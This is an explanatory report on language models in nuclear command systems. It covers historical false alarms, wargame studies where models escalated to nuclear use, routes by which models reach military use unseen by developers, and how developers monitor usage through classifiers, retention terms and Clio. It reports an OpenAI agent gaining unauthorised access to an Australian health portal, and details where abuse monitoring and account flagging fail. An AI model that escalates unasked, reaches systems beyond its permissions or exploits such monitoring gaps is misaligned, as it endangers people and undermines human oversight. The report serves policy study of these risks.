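On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The data came from a training scenario that had got into the live system. Several command centres displayed the same attack, but this wasn't independent confirmation because they all relied on NORAD's computers. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without him on board. Officers contacted the warning sites, learned that their sensors had detected no launches, and ended the alarm within minutes. The 1980 alarm ended in much the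 same way.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, though he was not certain. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile plumes.

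In each of these false alarms, somebody had information that did not depend on the faulty equipment: Khrushchev's whereabouts, the original sensor data or a judgement about how a nuclear war would start. If a language model summarised everything an officer sees, the officer could lose that independent check, unless they could still contact the sensor sites directly. The model could also help by including relevant facts in its summary, such as Khrushchev being in New York.

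These cases don't show how reliable human checks are, since a failed check might have started a nuclear war that nobody survived to record. Vaddi says nuclear states have since built systems that put no single person in Petrov's position.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In a 2024 experiment that Elbaum and Panter summarise, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each play the leaders of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

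In 2025 Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment to see whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They used one small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, and ran the game ten times for each change. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and reduced nuclear actions from 0.08 per country per game, or about six across the ten games, to none.

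Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score could reflect either better judgement or passivity. If a short instruction can make a model much calmer, another could presumably make it more aggressive, so an integrator's standing instructions may matter as much as its choice of model.

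Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports much more alarming results. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. By his count, 95 per cent of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. (A few of the paper's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices.)

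GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The number of games is small, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The result still deserves attention because a president might have very little time to decide.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) covers far more cases in a much simpler format. It has 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these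 answers recommended threats rather than use. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked the same question twice might get very different advice. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably give steadier answers, though not necessarily safer ones. Gemini was both the most consistent model and the one that chose nuclear use most often. The average rate of nuclear options was also higher when the model advised North Korea (31 per cent) than when it advised the United States (10 per cent), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

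### Do the results apply to real use?

GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 studies, so the gap between under 2 per cent of answers and 95 per cent of games must come largely from their designs. Repetition explains part of it, because if each decision had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, two players making about 16 decisions each would reach it in a little under half of their games. Payne's scale may explain some more. It ranks a threat of all-out attack above the use of tactical weapons, so a game with only such a threat seems to count towards the 95 per cent. His rules also required a winner, and some players were warned that "this opportunity may not come again".

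The wargame format itself may encourage escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames produce more nuclear use because they hide the human consequences. Vaddi says some human players "just like to pretend to use nukes". The three recent experiments can't show that models are more warlike than humans, because none of them had people play the same game or answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that comparison offered no nuclear options.

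A larger difficulty is that the models in these experiments play or advise leaders, while a model in real use would most likely summarise reports. A model that readily recommends a nuclear threat will not necessarily exaggerate the threats in the documents it reads. The experiments are more relevant to proposals like Peters's, in which a commander asks a model which option would end a war. The findings about inconsistency and sensitivity to wording probably apply more widely, because they do not depend on the model playing a leader. But Jensen and colleagues caution that their results hold only for the versions they tested, and that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently.

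### The case for using AI

The arithmetic of false alarms also supports using better software. In the illustration, a program that cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent without missing any attacks would raise the chance that a single alarm signals a real attack from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. A new source with truly independent errors would help even more. Narrow programs like the Space Force's filter for missile tracks could bring such improvements. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial for warning and detection, as long as the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

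The other main benefit would be time. Vaddi argues that faster detection and analysis could give a president a few more minutes and better information for deciding whether to attack, wait out the incoming strike or do something else. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that nobody had tested this against other ways of gaining time, such as changes in doctrine. They also feared that quick analysis could encourage leaders to decide quickly rather than use the extra minutes to deliberate.

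According to the workshop report, AI is most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can check the result. A missile filter meets some of these conditions because engineers can test it on past launches, but a summary of an adversary's intentions meets almost none of them.

### What the developer's ignorance adds

All these failures could happen even if the developer knew where its model was being used, but a developer that doesn't know cannot test the model for the task. If it knew that analysts would rely on the model in a crisis, it could test the model with long batches of contradictory reports, planted instructions and questions with a ten-minute deadline. Payne's results suggest that the deadline matters, since someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Anthropic has argued that current AI is not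 yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but a developer can make that kind of judgement only about uses it knows of.

The government can run its own tests, and for classified work it may be the only party with realistic data. In February 2025, however, the workshop's attendees knew of no official process or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into nuclear command. Safety reviews like those the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants could help, but a reviewer who does not know which model a product contains cannot look up that model's known weaknesses.

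Developers also discover faults after release. Suppose one finds that a version of its model often leaves out the word "not" when it translates long documents from a particular language. The developer fixes the fault in the next version and tells its customers. But the contractor may have downloaded the model without opening an account, so it receives no warning to pass on. The copy on the air-gapped network keeps making the mistake, and the analysts who use it have no reason to look for it.

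## How could a model end up in such a system without its developer knowing?

Usually nobody would have to hide anything from the developer. A company that builds on a model knows its supplier and its own customer, but it has little reason to tell one about the other. If the customer does secret work, the contract may forbid it. After two or three sales, the people who know which model is in a product may never meet the people who know what the product is for.

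### Products, clouds and components

The most familiar route is through an integrator. A developer licenses its model to a contractor, which builds it into an analysis or planning product and sells that product to an agency that does classified work. The developer knows the contractor and perhaps the kind of customer it serves. The contractor knows which agency bought the product and how it is set up, but only the agency knows what its staff ask and who reads the answers. Once the contractor installs the product on the agency's closed network, the developer can no longer track its use, because the requests, documents and answers all stay there.

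The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes an arrangement of this kind. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of partner companies, the best known being Palantir. Other contractors sell the government products that contain Claude. Anthropic knew the Pentagon was a customer, but the court lists as undisputed that the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. There is no public case of an integrator supplying a model to a classified customer unknown to the developer, though such a case would be unlikely to become public.

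A cloud company can also resell the model in a catalogue of models from many developers, from which an agency or contractor picks one. The cloud company knows which account called which model and how much the account owes. The account may belong to the agency, a contractor or a reseller that buys computing for several agencies. The developer receives payment and whatever customer information its agreement with the cloud company provides for. Use of the model often can't be traced past the account, because the name on a bill shows who pays but not which programme uses the answers.

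No public case shows a model reaching nuclear command through cloud resale. In the nearest public case, a mild one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its requests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with "third-party partners" and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. The court does not say whether those partners were cloud companies, or whether Anthropic already knew that the agency was a customer. Users complain about refusals, but if the model had answered every request fluently and got some of the answers slightly wrong, Anthropic might not have heard about it.

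A subcontractor's component is harder to trace. Suppose the main contractor on a planning system buys a document search tool from a small firm, and the tool ranks results with a language model. The firm may not know which military system its tool is going into, and the main contractor may know only that the tool meets the specification, not which model it uses. The agency deals with the main contractor. The model's developer sees a small software company with an ordinary business account, or no customer at all if the firm used an open-weight model.

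No such case is public, but there is indirect evidence that contractors do not keep full records of the models in their supply chains. In March 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon told contractors to certify within 180 days that they had removed the company's products from their Pentagon work. According to the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by TechNet and three other technology associations, contractors had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract", and then find every point of contact. A contractor with a complete inventory could have done this quickly. The associations had reason to stress the difficulty, because they were arguing that the order was too burdensome, but most contractors probably had no such inventory. The procurement law behind the order covers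 products with "embedded or incidental" information technology, so the government has the authority to exclude a hidden component once somebody has found it.

### Open weights: the Chinese use of Llama

A military institute can download an open-weight model directly after the developer publishes the files, with no one else involved. The developer may know how often people have downloaded the files from official sites, but not who copied them afterwards or what for. This route has the best-documented military case because the researchers published their work.

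*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model called ChatBIT. Two of the six researchers were from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others were from civilian universities. They wanted a model for open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from public material, and thought existing models invented too much to be usable. They further trained Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects, collected from the internet. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of the same Meta model, on all four of their measures.

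Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. They measured this with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model can score well by learning the style of the references, and one wrong number would barely lower an answer's score. The scores are good evidence that a PLA institute adapted an American model, but much weaker evidence that the result was fit for intelligence work.

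The case became widely known through Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report. They quote the paper's plans to explore strategic planning, simulation training and "command decision-making" as later uses. The paper did not specify whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm what it was capable of. (Reuters calls the base model Llama 2 13B and dates its release to February 2023. That is when Meta released the first LLaMA, which is also the model named in the paper's abstract.)

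Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy prohibits use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Pomfret and Pang point out that Meta has few ways to enforce this once the files are public. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most such models, and doubted that the researchers had achieved much. The comparison is not quite fair, because adapting a finished model normally takes far less data than training one from scratch. Nothing in Meta's reply suggests that it knew of the project before the paper appeared.

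*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes two projects besides ChatBIT, both at Chinese state arms companies and based on Llama 2. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used the model to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, and reported that scores for the jamming strategy rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at NORINCO, which makes weapons for ground forces, explored using it to control simulated troops in training exercises. Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers". These projects are known because the researchers published papers about them. A military unit that adapted a model for a secret system would not publish, so the known cases probably overrepresent early research relative to working systems.

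A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and contractors would use Llama. Fortune (2024) noted that the licence still said the model was not for military applications. When Meta makes an exception to its own rules, it knows about the partner, but it would not see what a contractor did with a copy on a classified network.

Chinese developers are in the same position. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges that the PLA "very likely" adopted models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. One defence contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based tool for open-source intelligence. Such a tool would combine open weights with an integrator's product. Haver warns that companies selling these tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

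The same study describes a patent that comes closer to the functions of nuclear command. A NORINCO research institute applied for it in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. The patent proposes adapting ChatGLM, an open-weight Chinese model, using datasets that include one on command, control and communications. One of its ready-made instructions is for a commander or policymaker and takes "early warning system outputs" as input. That phrase could refer to something other than missile warning. The patent shows that engineers at a state arms company were thinking about this use, but not that anyone built the system.

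### A new model trained on another model's answers

In distillation, engineers send many requests to one model (the teacher), save the answers, and train a second model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights, its own name and often a different owner. If the teacher runs on its developer's machines, the developer can see the requests but not what happens to the answers. If the teacher is open-weight, the developer doesn't see the requests either. A company that buys the student may never learn that there was a teacher. If it wants two models whose errors are independent, it could buy from two unrelated suppliers and still get two students of the same teacher.

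The best public evidence of military interest in distillation is a Chinese patent application from September 2024, also in Haver's study. The Systems Engineering Institute of the Academy of Military Science proposed a method "based on large language model distillation" that pairs large models with small ones to write intelligence summaries quickly and cheaply. The application names OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and several versions of Llama. It also names Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind never released to the public, so the list can't simply be a record of what the institute used. It may only be a survey of models that would suit the method. Nobody has publicly shown that a distilled model is in use in a nuclear command system.

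### Code and analysis that outlast the model

A model can also affect a system that never contacts it. Suppose an engineer asks a model to write the part of a program that converts radar messages into a standard format. A colleague reviews the code, it passes its tests, and the team adds it to thousands of other lines. The finished program contains no model and sends no requests to one. The engineer knows where the code came from, but a contractor who takes over maintenance three years later probably doesn't. If the model's developer hosted the session, it received a request for a format converter, much like many others.

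TechNet's brief says that companies use Claude to write code "at every level of the stack", meaning all the layers of software on which their products depend. It adds that companies cannot cleanly remove this code and often can't easily tell whether Claude wrote a particular line. The associations' interest in the case matters less here, because code is text and looks the same whoever wrote it, so companies can't identify the source unless somebody kept a record. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also found that contractors supply the government with products they created using Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". Neither document mentions a nuclear system, and no public case involves one.

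A system that contains code written by a model depends on the model less than a system that runs it live. The code does the same thing every time, engineers can read and test it, and later updates to the model can't change it. A mistake in it is an ordinary software bug. The new risk is that the same bug could appear in several programs that ought to be independent, because their programmers all asked the same model. Companies also use Claude to test the security of their products and look for vulnerabilities, according to the brief, so the same model may both write code and check it.

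Analysis is harder to check than code. An analyst might ask a model how long a type of missile unit needs to leave its base, and put "about ninety minutes" in a report. A planner then enters ninety minutes into a planning program as the default value. The program runs as designed, so software tests don't reveal that the number is wrong. Once somebody copies the number without its source, people who use it can no longer tell that it came from a model.

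### Ordinary accounts and disguised customers

Staff can bring a model into official work without any procurement. For example, an analyst with a private subscription might paste in foreign news reports, ask for a summary, and use it in an assessment. Because the analyst signed up as a private person, the developer has only an email address, a payment card and the text of the conversation, and can't readily connect the account to the government. The analyst's employer and the commander who reads the assessment may not know that a model was used.

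Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data about Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. They are writing about tools offered to government customers, but an officer in a hurry could ask a similar question on a private account, using press reports. Official platforms such as GenAI.mil presumably make this less tempting. No case of such use in nuclear command is publicly known, but staff who had broken the rules would have good reason to keep quiet.

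Some customers may also hide their identity on purpose. A military institute could have a trading company, a university or a reseller open the account, so that the developer knows only the intermediary. A government could buy this way for its own secret programmes or to get around a foreign company's restrictions.

Public evidence of this is thin, and no public case shows a concealed account serving a nuclear command system. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues from Zhejiang University and an AVIC aircraft design institute tested models including GPT and DeepSeek as decision-makers for simulated swarms. The abstract does not identify who held the GPT account, and nothing in it suggests concealment, since the university may have used its own. Haver thinks it very likely that the PLA and China's arms industry have used OpenAI's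 models to build intelligence tools, but some of the evidence is ambiguous. For example, one patent application from a PLA university has OpenAI's logo in its diagrams but names versions of Llama in its text, so it is unclear whether the university used any OpenAI product.

### An agent that nobody connected

An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as opening websites and running programs, can also reach a government system that nobody linked it to. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up Australian health spending gained unauthorised access to files on a government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached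 patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach. OpenAI took about two months to notice, even though it was running the agent itself. But a public website is much easier to reach than an air-gapped command network.

### Which routes could reach nuclear command?

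Accreditation, air gaps and testing protect the core systems of NC3. Accreditation, the formal approval for a system to handle information of a given sensitivity, takes time and creates records. For example, Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects followed 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. An air gap separates a system from outside networks, which stops its software from calling a model hosted elsewhere. Testing checks whether software does what it should, and a language model that words its answer differently each time would stand out in equipment that engineers expect to be predictable.

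No public data exist on how often each route is used, so the order in this table is a judgement based on those barriers. The third column covers systems used directly in nuclear command, and the last covers intelligence and planning that feed into it.

| Route | Main barrier | Inside NC3 | Upstream of NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or analysis written with a model | Testing, for code only | Most plausible | Very plausible |
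| Integrator's product | Accreditation | Plausible for advice | Very plausible |
| Adapted open weights | Accreditation and testing | Plausible for advice | Very plausible |
| Subcontractor's component | Accreditation, if it covers components | Plausible for advice | Plausible |
| Cloud resale | Air gap, except on classified clouds | Less plausible | Very plausible |
| Model trained on another's answers | Accreditation and testing | Less plausible | Plausible |
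| Staff member's ordinary account | Air gap | Very unlikely | Very plausible |
| Account that conceals the customer | Air gap | Very unlikely | Plausible |

Code written with a model is the most likely route because it can pass all three barriers. It crosses an air gap like any other software, and good code passes its tests whoever wrote it. Among the routes that involve a live model, an integrator's product is the most likely in the United States, since integrators know how to get systems accredited. The developer would then probably know about the contractor and perhaps the agency, but not the nuclear use. In China, adapted open weights look at least as likely, given the published research. A distilled model faces the same barriers as other open weights but takes an extra step to produce. Private and disguised accounts are the least likely route because a computer on an air-gapped network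 can't log in to them.

An integrator's product could also move closer to nuclear command after the sale. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services and use AI to analyse the incoming information. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A tool that the Pentagon bought for conventional operations could therefore start supplying information to nuclear commanders without a new contract that might alert the developer. The integration may be far off, since in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still recommending that the Pentagon create a framework to guide its investments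 and measure progress.

The barriers are much weaker against advisory uses. A tool that briefs STRATCOM's commander would need accreditation, but the security certificates that Claude holds for unclassified government work, for example, cover the protection of information, not whether a summary leaves out an important report. The air gap would not prevent the tool from being installed, but it would keep the tool from contacting its developer. Testers could check whether the tool runs and cites real documents, but they would have no known answers against which to check its assessments of an adversary's intentions.

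All three barriers can be irrelevant to a model used upstream of the system. If an office works from public material, its summarising tool needs approval only for unclassified work. Staff then bring the finished assessment across the air gap as text, like any other report.

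## What can a developer see of how its model is used?

The host can technically read both the answer and everything in the request, including the integrator's instructions and a key that identifies the account. It can't observe what the official does with the answer, because that happens on the customer's side. A developer's visibility into who uses its model, for what and with what result therefore depends first on whether the developer is also the host, and then on what its contracts let it keep.

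### What the companies' terms allow

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may include prompts, answers and the results of automated checks. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request, with a few exceptions such as images that may show child abuse. These customers are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for a particular customer and model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read whatever the automated checks flag.

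Even without the prompts, OpenAI collects what it calls system data, such as billing records, usage statistics and profiles of people who log in to its services directly. An official who uses a contractor's software never logs in to OpenAI, so has no profile there. System data also include the "structured output schema", a template from the customer's software that lists the fields an answer must contain. Fields called "missile type" and "confidence of attack" would reveal a lot about what the model was being used for, but a cautious contractor could choose names that hid this.

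In June 2026, Anthropic tightened its terms for the models listed in its *Covered Models*, which include its most capable ones. It now keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, whichever company's platform the customer uses. Eligible customers can temporarily use some of them for internal work without retention, but Anthropic's automated checks still examine that traffic as it passes through.

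When a cloud company hosts the model, the retained data may never reach the developer. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, data from customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's model service stay with that cloud company. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only the AWS team controls, and the developer cannot access the logs, prompts or answers there. The European Sovereign Cloud version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, that AWS staff may review what the automated checks flag, and that AWS doesn't share the retained data with developers. Terms may differ by region and have changed over time. In June 2026, AWS still described a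 setting that shared customers' data with developers and was compulsory for certain models.

Google's terms are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. Google Cloud's abuse monitoring page, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, states that customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let Google share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Perhaps Anthropic's software analyses the data inside Google's cloud, which would make both descriptions true. For most of its own Gemini models, Google logs prompts only when an automated check finds something suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. By default, it exempts customers with a negotiated Master Agreement from this logging. A large contractor or government agency seems more likely to have such an agreement than a small firm, so Google may see the least of how the customers most relevant to this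 report use its models.

Microsoft hosts models from developers such as Meta and Mistral on its own machines and processes the prompts, while the developers set the price and licence terms. For models that Microsoft sells directly, including OpenAI's, Microsoft staff may look for patterns of misuse in prompts and answers, but larger customers can apply to change this monitoring. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. The cloud company that sells access to a model does not always host it. An agency that uses Claude through Microsoft may be sending its prompts to machines that Anthropic manages.

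These terms all apply to commercial services. Government clouds have separate contracts that are mostly not public, so the table's row on them is partly inference. The table shows what the developer can see, and a cloud company often sees more.

| Form of supply | Customer identity | Prompts | System instructions | Outputs | Final user | Ability to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API, standard terms | Account holder | Yes, typically for about 30 days | Yes, sent with the prompt | Yes, kept with the prompt | Only if they log in directly | Yes |
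| Developer's API, zero retention | Account holder | Automated checks only | Automated checks only | Automated checks only | Only if they log in directly | Yes |
| Commercial cloud, another company's model | What the cloud company passes on | Usually no; Google requires sharing for some Claude models | Same as prompts | Same as prompts | No | Usually through the cloud company |
| Commercial cloud, the cloud company's own model | Account holder | Often only flagged prompts, with exemptions | Same as prompts | Depends on the model | Rarely | Yes |
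| Government cloud | The agency or contractor, if the contract names it | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no | No | Probably through the cloud company |
| Air-gapped system | The buyer named in the contract | No | No | No | No | No remote control; can withhold updates |
| Open-weight model, run privately | No | No | No | No | No | No; can only enforce the licence in court |

System instructions have their own column because they are often the best clue to purpose. A prompt might be only "summarise these", while the instructions specify that the reader is a watch officer. Both are sent in the same request, so the developer nearly always sees both or neither.

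### Checking who the customer is

The simplest way for a developer to find out about a sensitive use is to ask before opening the account. For a thorough check, the developer would first look up the company's registration and owners, then compare them with sanctions lists, confirm that the person signing up works there, and ask what the product is for and who will receive it. The developer could repeat the check if the account's traffic changed sharply.

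Ordinary checks are lighter. Before a customer can use the most capable third-party models on Google Cloud, someone with the right administrator permission must confirm, once per project, that they have authority to bind their organisation. This creates legal responsibility, but it is only the customer's own declaration. In the trade-press article *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Willing (2026) describes a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around the most advanced AI systems. That is probably too sweeping, since Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved partners, but it fairly describes many ordinary accounts.

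Some customers tell the developer about a sensitive use because they need permission. AWS tells public-sector customers that developers prohibit some uses and allow others only by exception, and advises them to read the rules before building anything. An agency that requests an exception has to explain its plans. The developer learns of a use this way only if the use is restricted and the agency asks, and summarising documents is unlikely to be restricted.

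Even a perfect identity check identifies only the account holder, which may be a contractor with customers of its own. Someone else may also use the account with stolen credentials, and Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved them.

### Automated flags and human review

No company could read millions of conversations a day, so software screens them first. A classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a category and a score, for example "weapons, 0.93". Developers and cloud companies usually run one on the prompt, the answer or both. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the answer, record a flag or both. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false flags.

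Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read conversations retained under its rules for covered models. When the software flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system logs each access in a record the reviewer can't alter. The reviewer has to judge whether the text breaks the usage rules or only resembles text that does, and would normally want to see more of the account's traffic before deciding.

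The host may also ask the customer how it is using the model. AWS emails its questions to the address on the account and can suspend access if nobody replies. A contractor could truthfully answer that it sells document software to the government and isn't allowed to discuss its clients, and the host would have to decide whether to accept that. Google and OpenAI can also restrict or suspend accounts. In nuclear command, a suspension during a crisis could be dangerous, because an office might lose a tool it relies on.

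### Illustration: 101,000 flags

Suppose a developer handles 100 million requests in a month, and 1,000 of them support nuclear command. A classifier catches 95 per cent of those, or 950. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,999,000 requests, which is about 100,000. Reviewers receive about 101,000 flags, and under 1 per cent of them are correct. Checking each flag for two minutes would take nearly 3,400 hours, about a month's work for 21 people.

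Counting flags by account works much better. Suppose the requests come from 100,000 accounts with 1,000 requests each, and all the requests of interest come from ten accounts, 100 from each. An ordinary account collects one false flag on average, while each of the ten collects about 96 flags. If reviewers open only accounts with ten or more flags, they find all ten accounts of interest, and an ordinary account would almost never reach ten flags by chance.

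This calculation wrongly treats false flags as random. Historians, arms control institutes and wargame designers regularly write about nuclear command, and a classifier will repeatedly make the same mistake about them. Suppose it falsely flags 2 per cent of the requests from 200 such accounts. Each account collects about 20 false flags, and nearly all the accounts pass the limit.

| What reviewers examine | Real cases found | False alarms | Share that are real |
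|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged request | 950 requests | About 100,000 | Under 1% |
| Accounts with ten or more flags, errors random | 10 accounts | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| Accounts with ten or more flags, errors concentrated in 200 accounts | 10 accounts | About 200 | About 5% |

A team can still investigate 210 accounts in a month, and many would be easy to dismiss because a public website shows who the customer is, such as a university's history department. But the method depends on how requests are divided among accounts. If the 1,000 requests of interest came from 1,000 different accounts, each would have about two flags and be hard to tell from an ordinary account. If a large integrator sent a million requests from many clients through a single account, that account would collect about 1,000 false flags, and 95 real ones from one command post would barely change the total.

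### Looking for patterns without reading the content

Companies have recently built systems that combine evidence in this way for customers who won't let them keep data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews one called Private Safety Processing. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's storage, or on OpenAI's storage encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's software examines related requests together for risks that no single request reveals. If it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. Staff can act on the account, but they see the content only if the customer shares it.

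Anthropic announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company argues that sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it isn't enough. Its software can analyse a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's cloud account. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

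This design suits a bank worried about a thief with an employee's password, since the bank wants to catch the thief too. It works less well when the concern is the customer's own official work. If an intelligence agency used a model to prepare warnings for nuclear commanders, an alert about this would go to the agency, which already knows. Under OpenAI's design, the company would at least receive a category, but only if someone had created one for that kind of work. Anthropic's examples of what its system looks for are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen credentials. Summarising reports for a government entitled to read them is neither, and it may not break any rule.

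### A classifier for nuclear content

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear conversations that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. The NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The developers validated the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real conversations, and the NNSA checked its classifications. Anthropic reports 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing and has deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic.

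If the 96 per cent refers to about 300 prompts, the classifier made about a dozen mistakes. Accuracy combines missed threats with false flags, which have very different consequences when nearly all traffic is harmless. A test this small can't establish a false-flag rate as low as the 0.1 per cent in the illustration. Even if half the prompts were harmless and the classifier got every one right, the true false-flag rate could be as high as 2 per cent by the usual statistical standard. Anthropic says that early data from real conversations suggest the classifier works well. Real conversations are a more relevant test, but they are harder to score because nobody knows the right answer for every one.

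A larger problem for nuclear command is that the classifier is designed to detect questions about weapon design. Those questions tend to use unusual technical vocabulary, and the answer itself is dangerous because the details help the wrong person whatever happens next. The NNSA's experts can read one exchange and judge whether it is worrying. Use in command has no such distinguishing features. A staff officer who asks for a shorter version of a report on troop movements needs no weapons physics and receives no secret from the model. The classifier should pass this request as harmless, which is correct by the standard it was designed to apply.

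A developer could train another classifier to detect use in nuclear command, based on clues such as the names of headquarters, classification markings, message formats and terms from missile warning. It might catch a careless integrator, but it would also flag historians and wargame designers, who use that vocabulary more freely than officers trying to conceal their work. The most sensitive training examples would be classified, so the developer would need help from the government it was trying to monitor. If the work took place on an air-gapped network, the classifier would have no traffic to examine.

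### Clio: finding uses nobody thought to look for

Classifiers find only what somebody has told them to look for. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to describe what people do with the model without a list drawn up in advance. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how an attacker could extract private information from Clio, describes the main stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
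2. Software groups notes with similar meanings.
3. A model describes each group in general terms.
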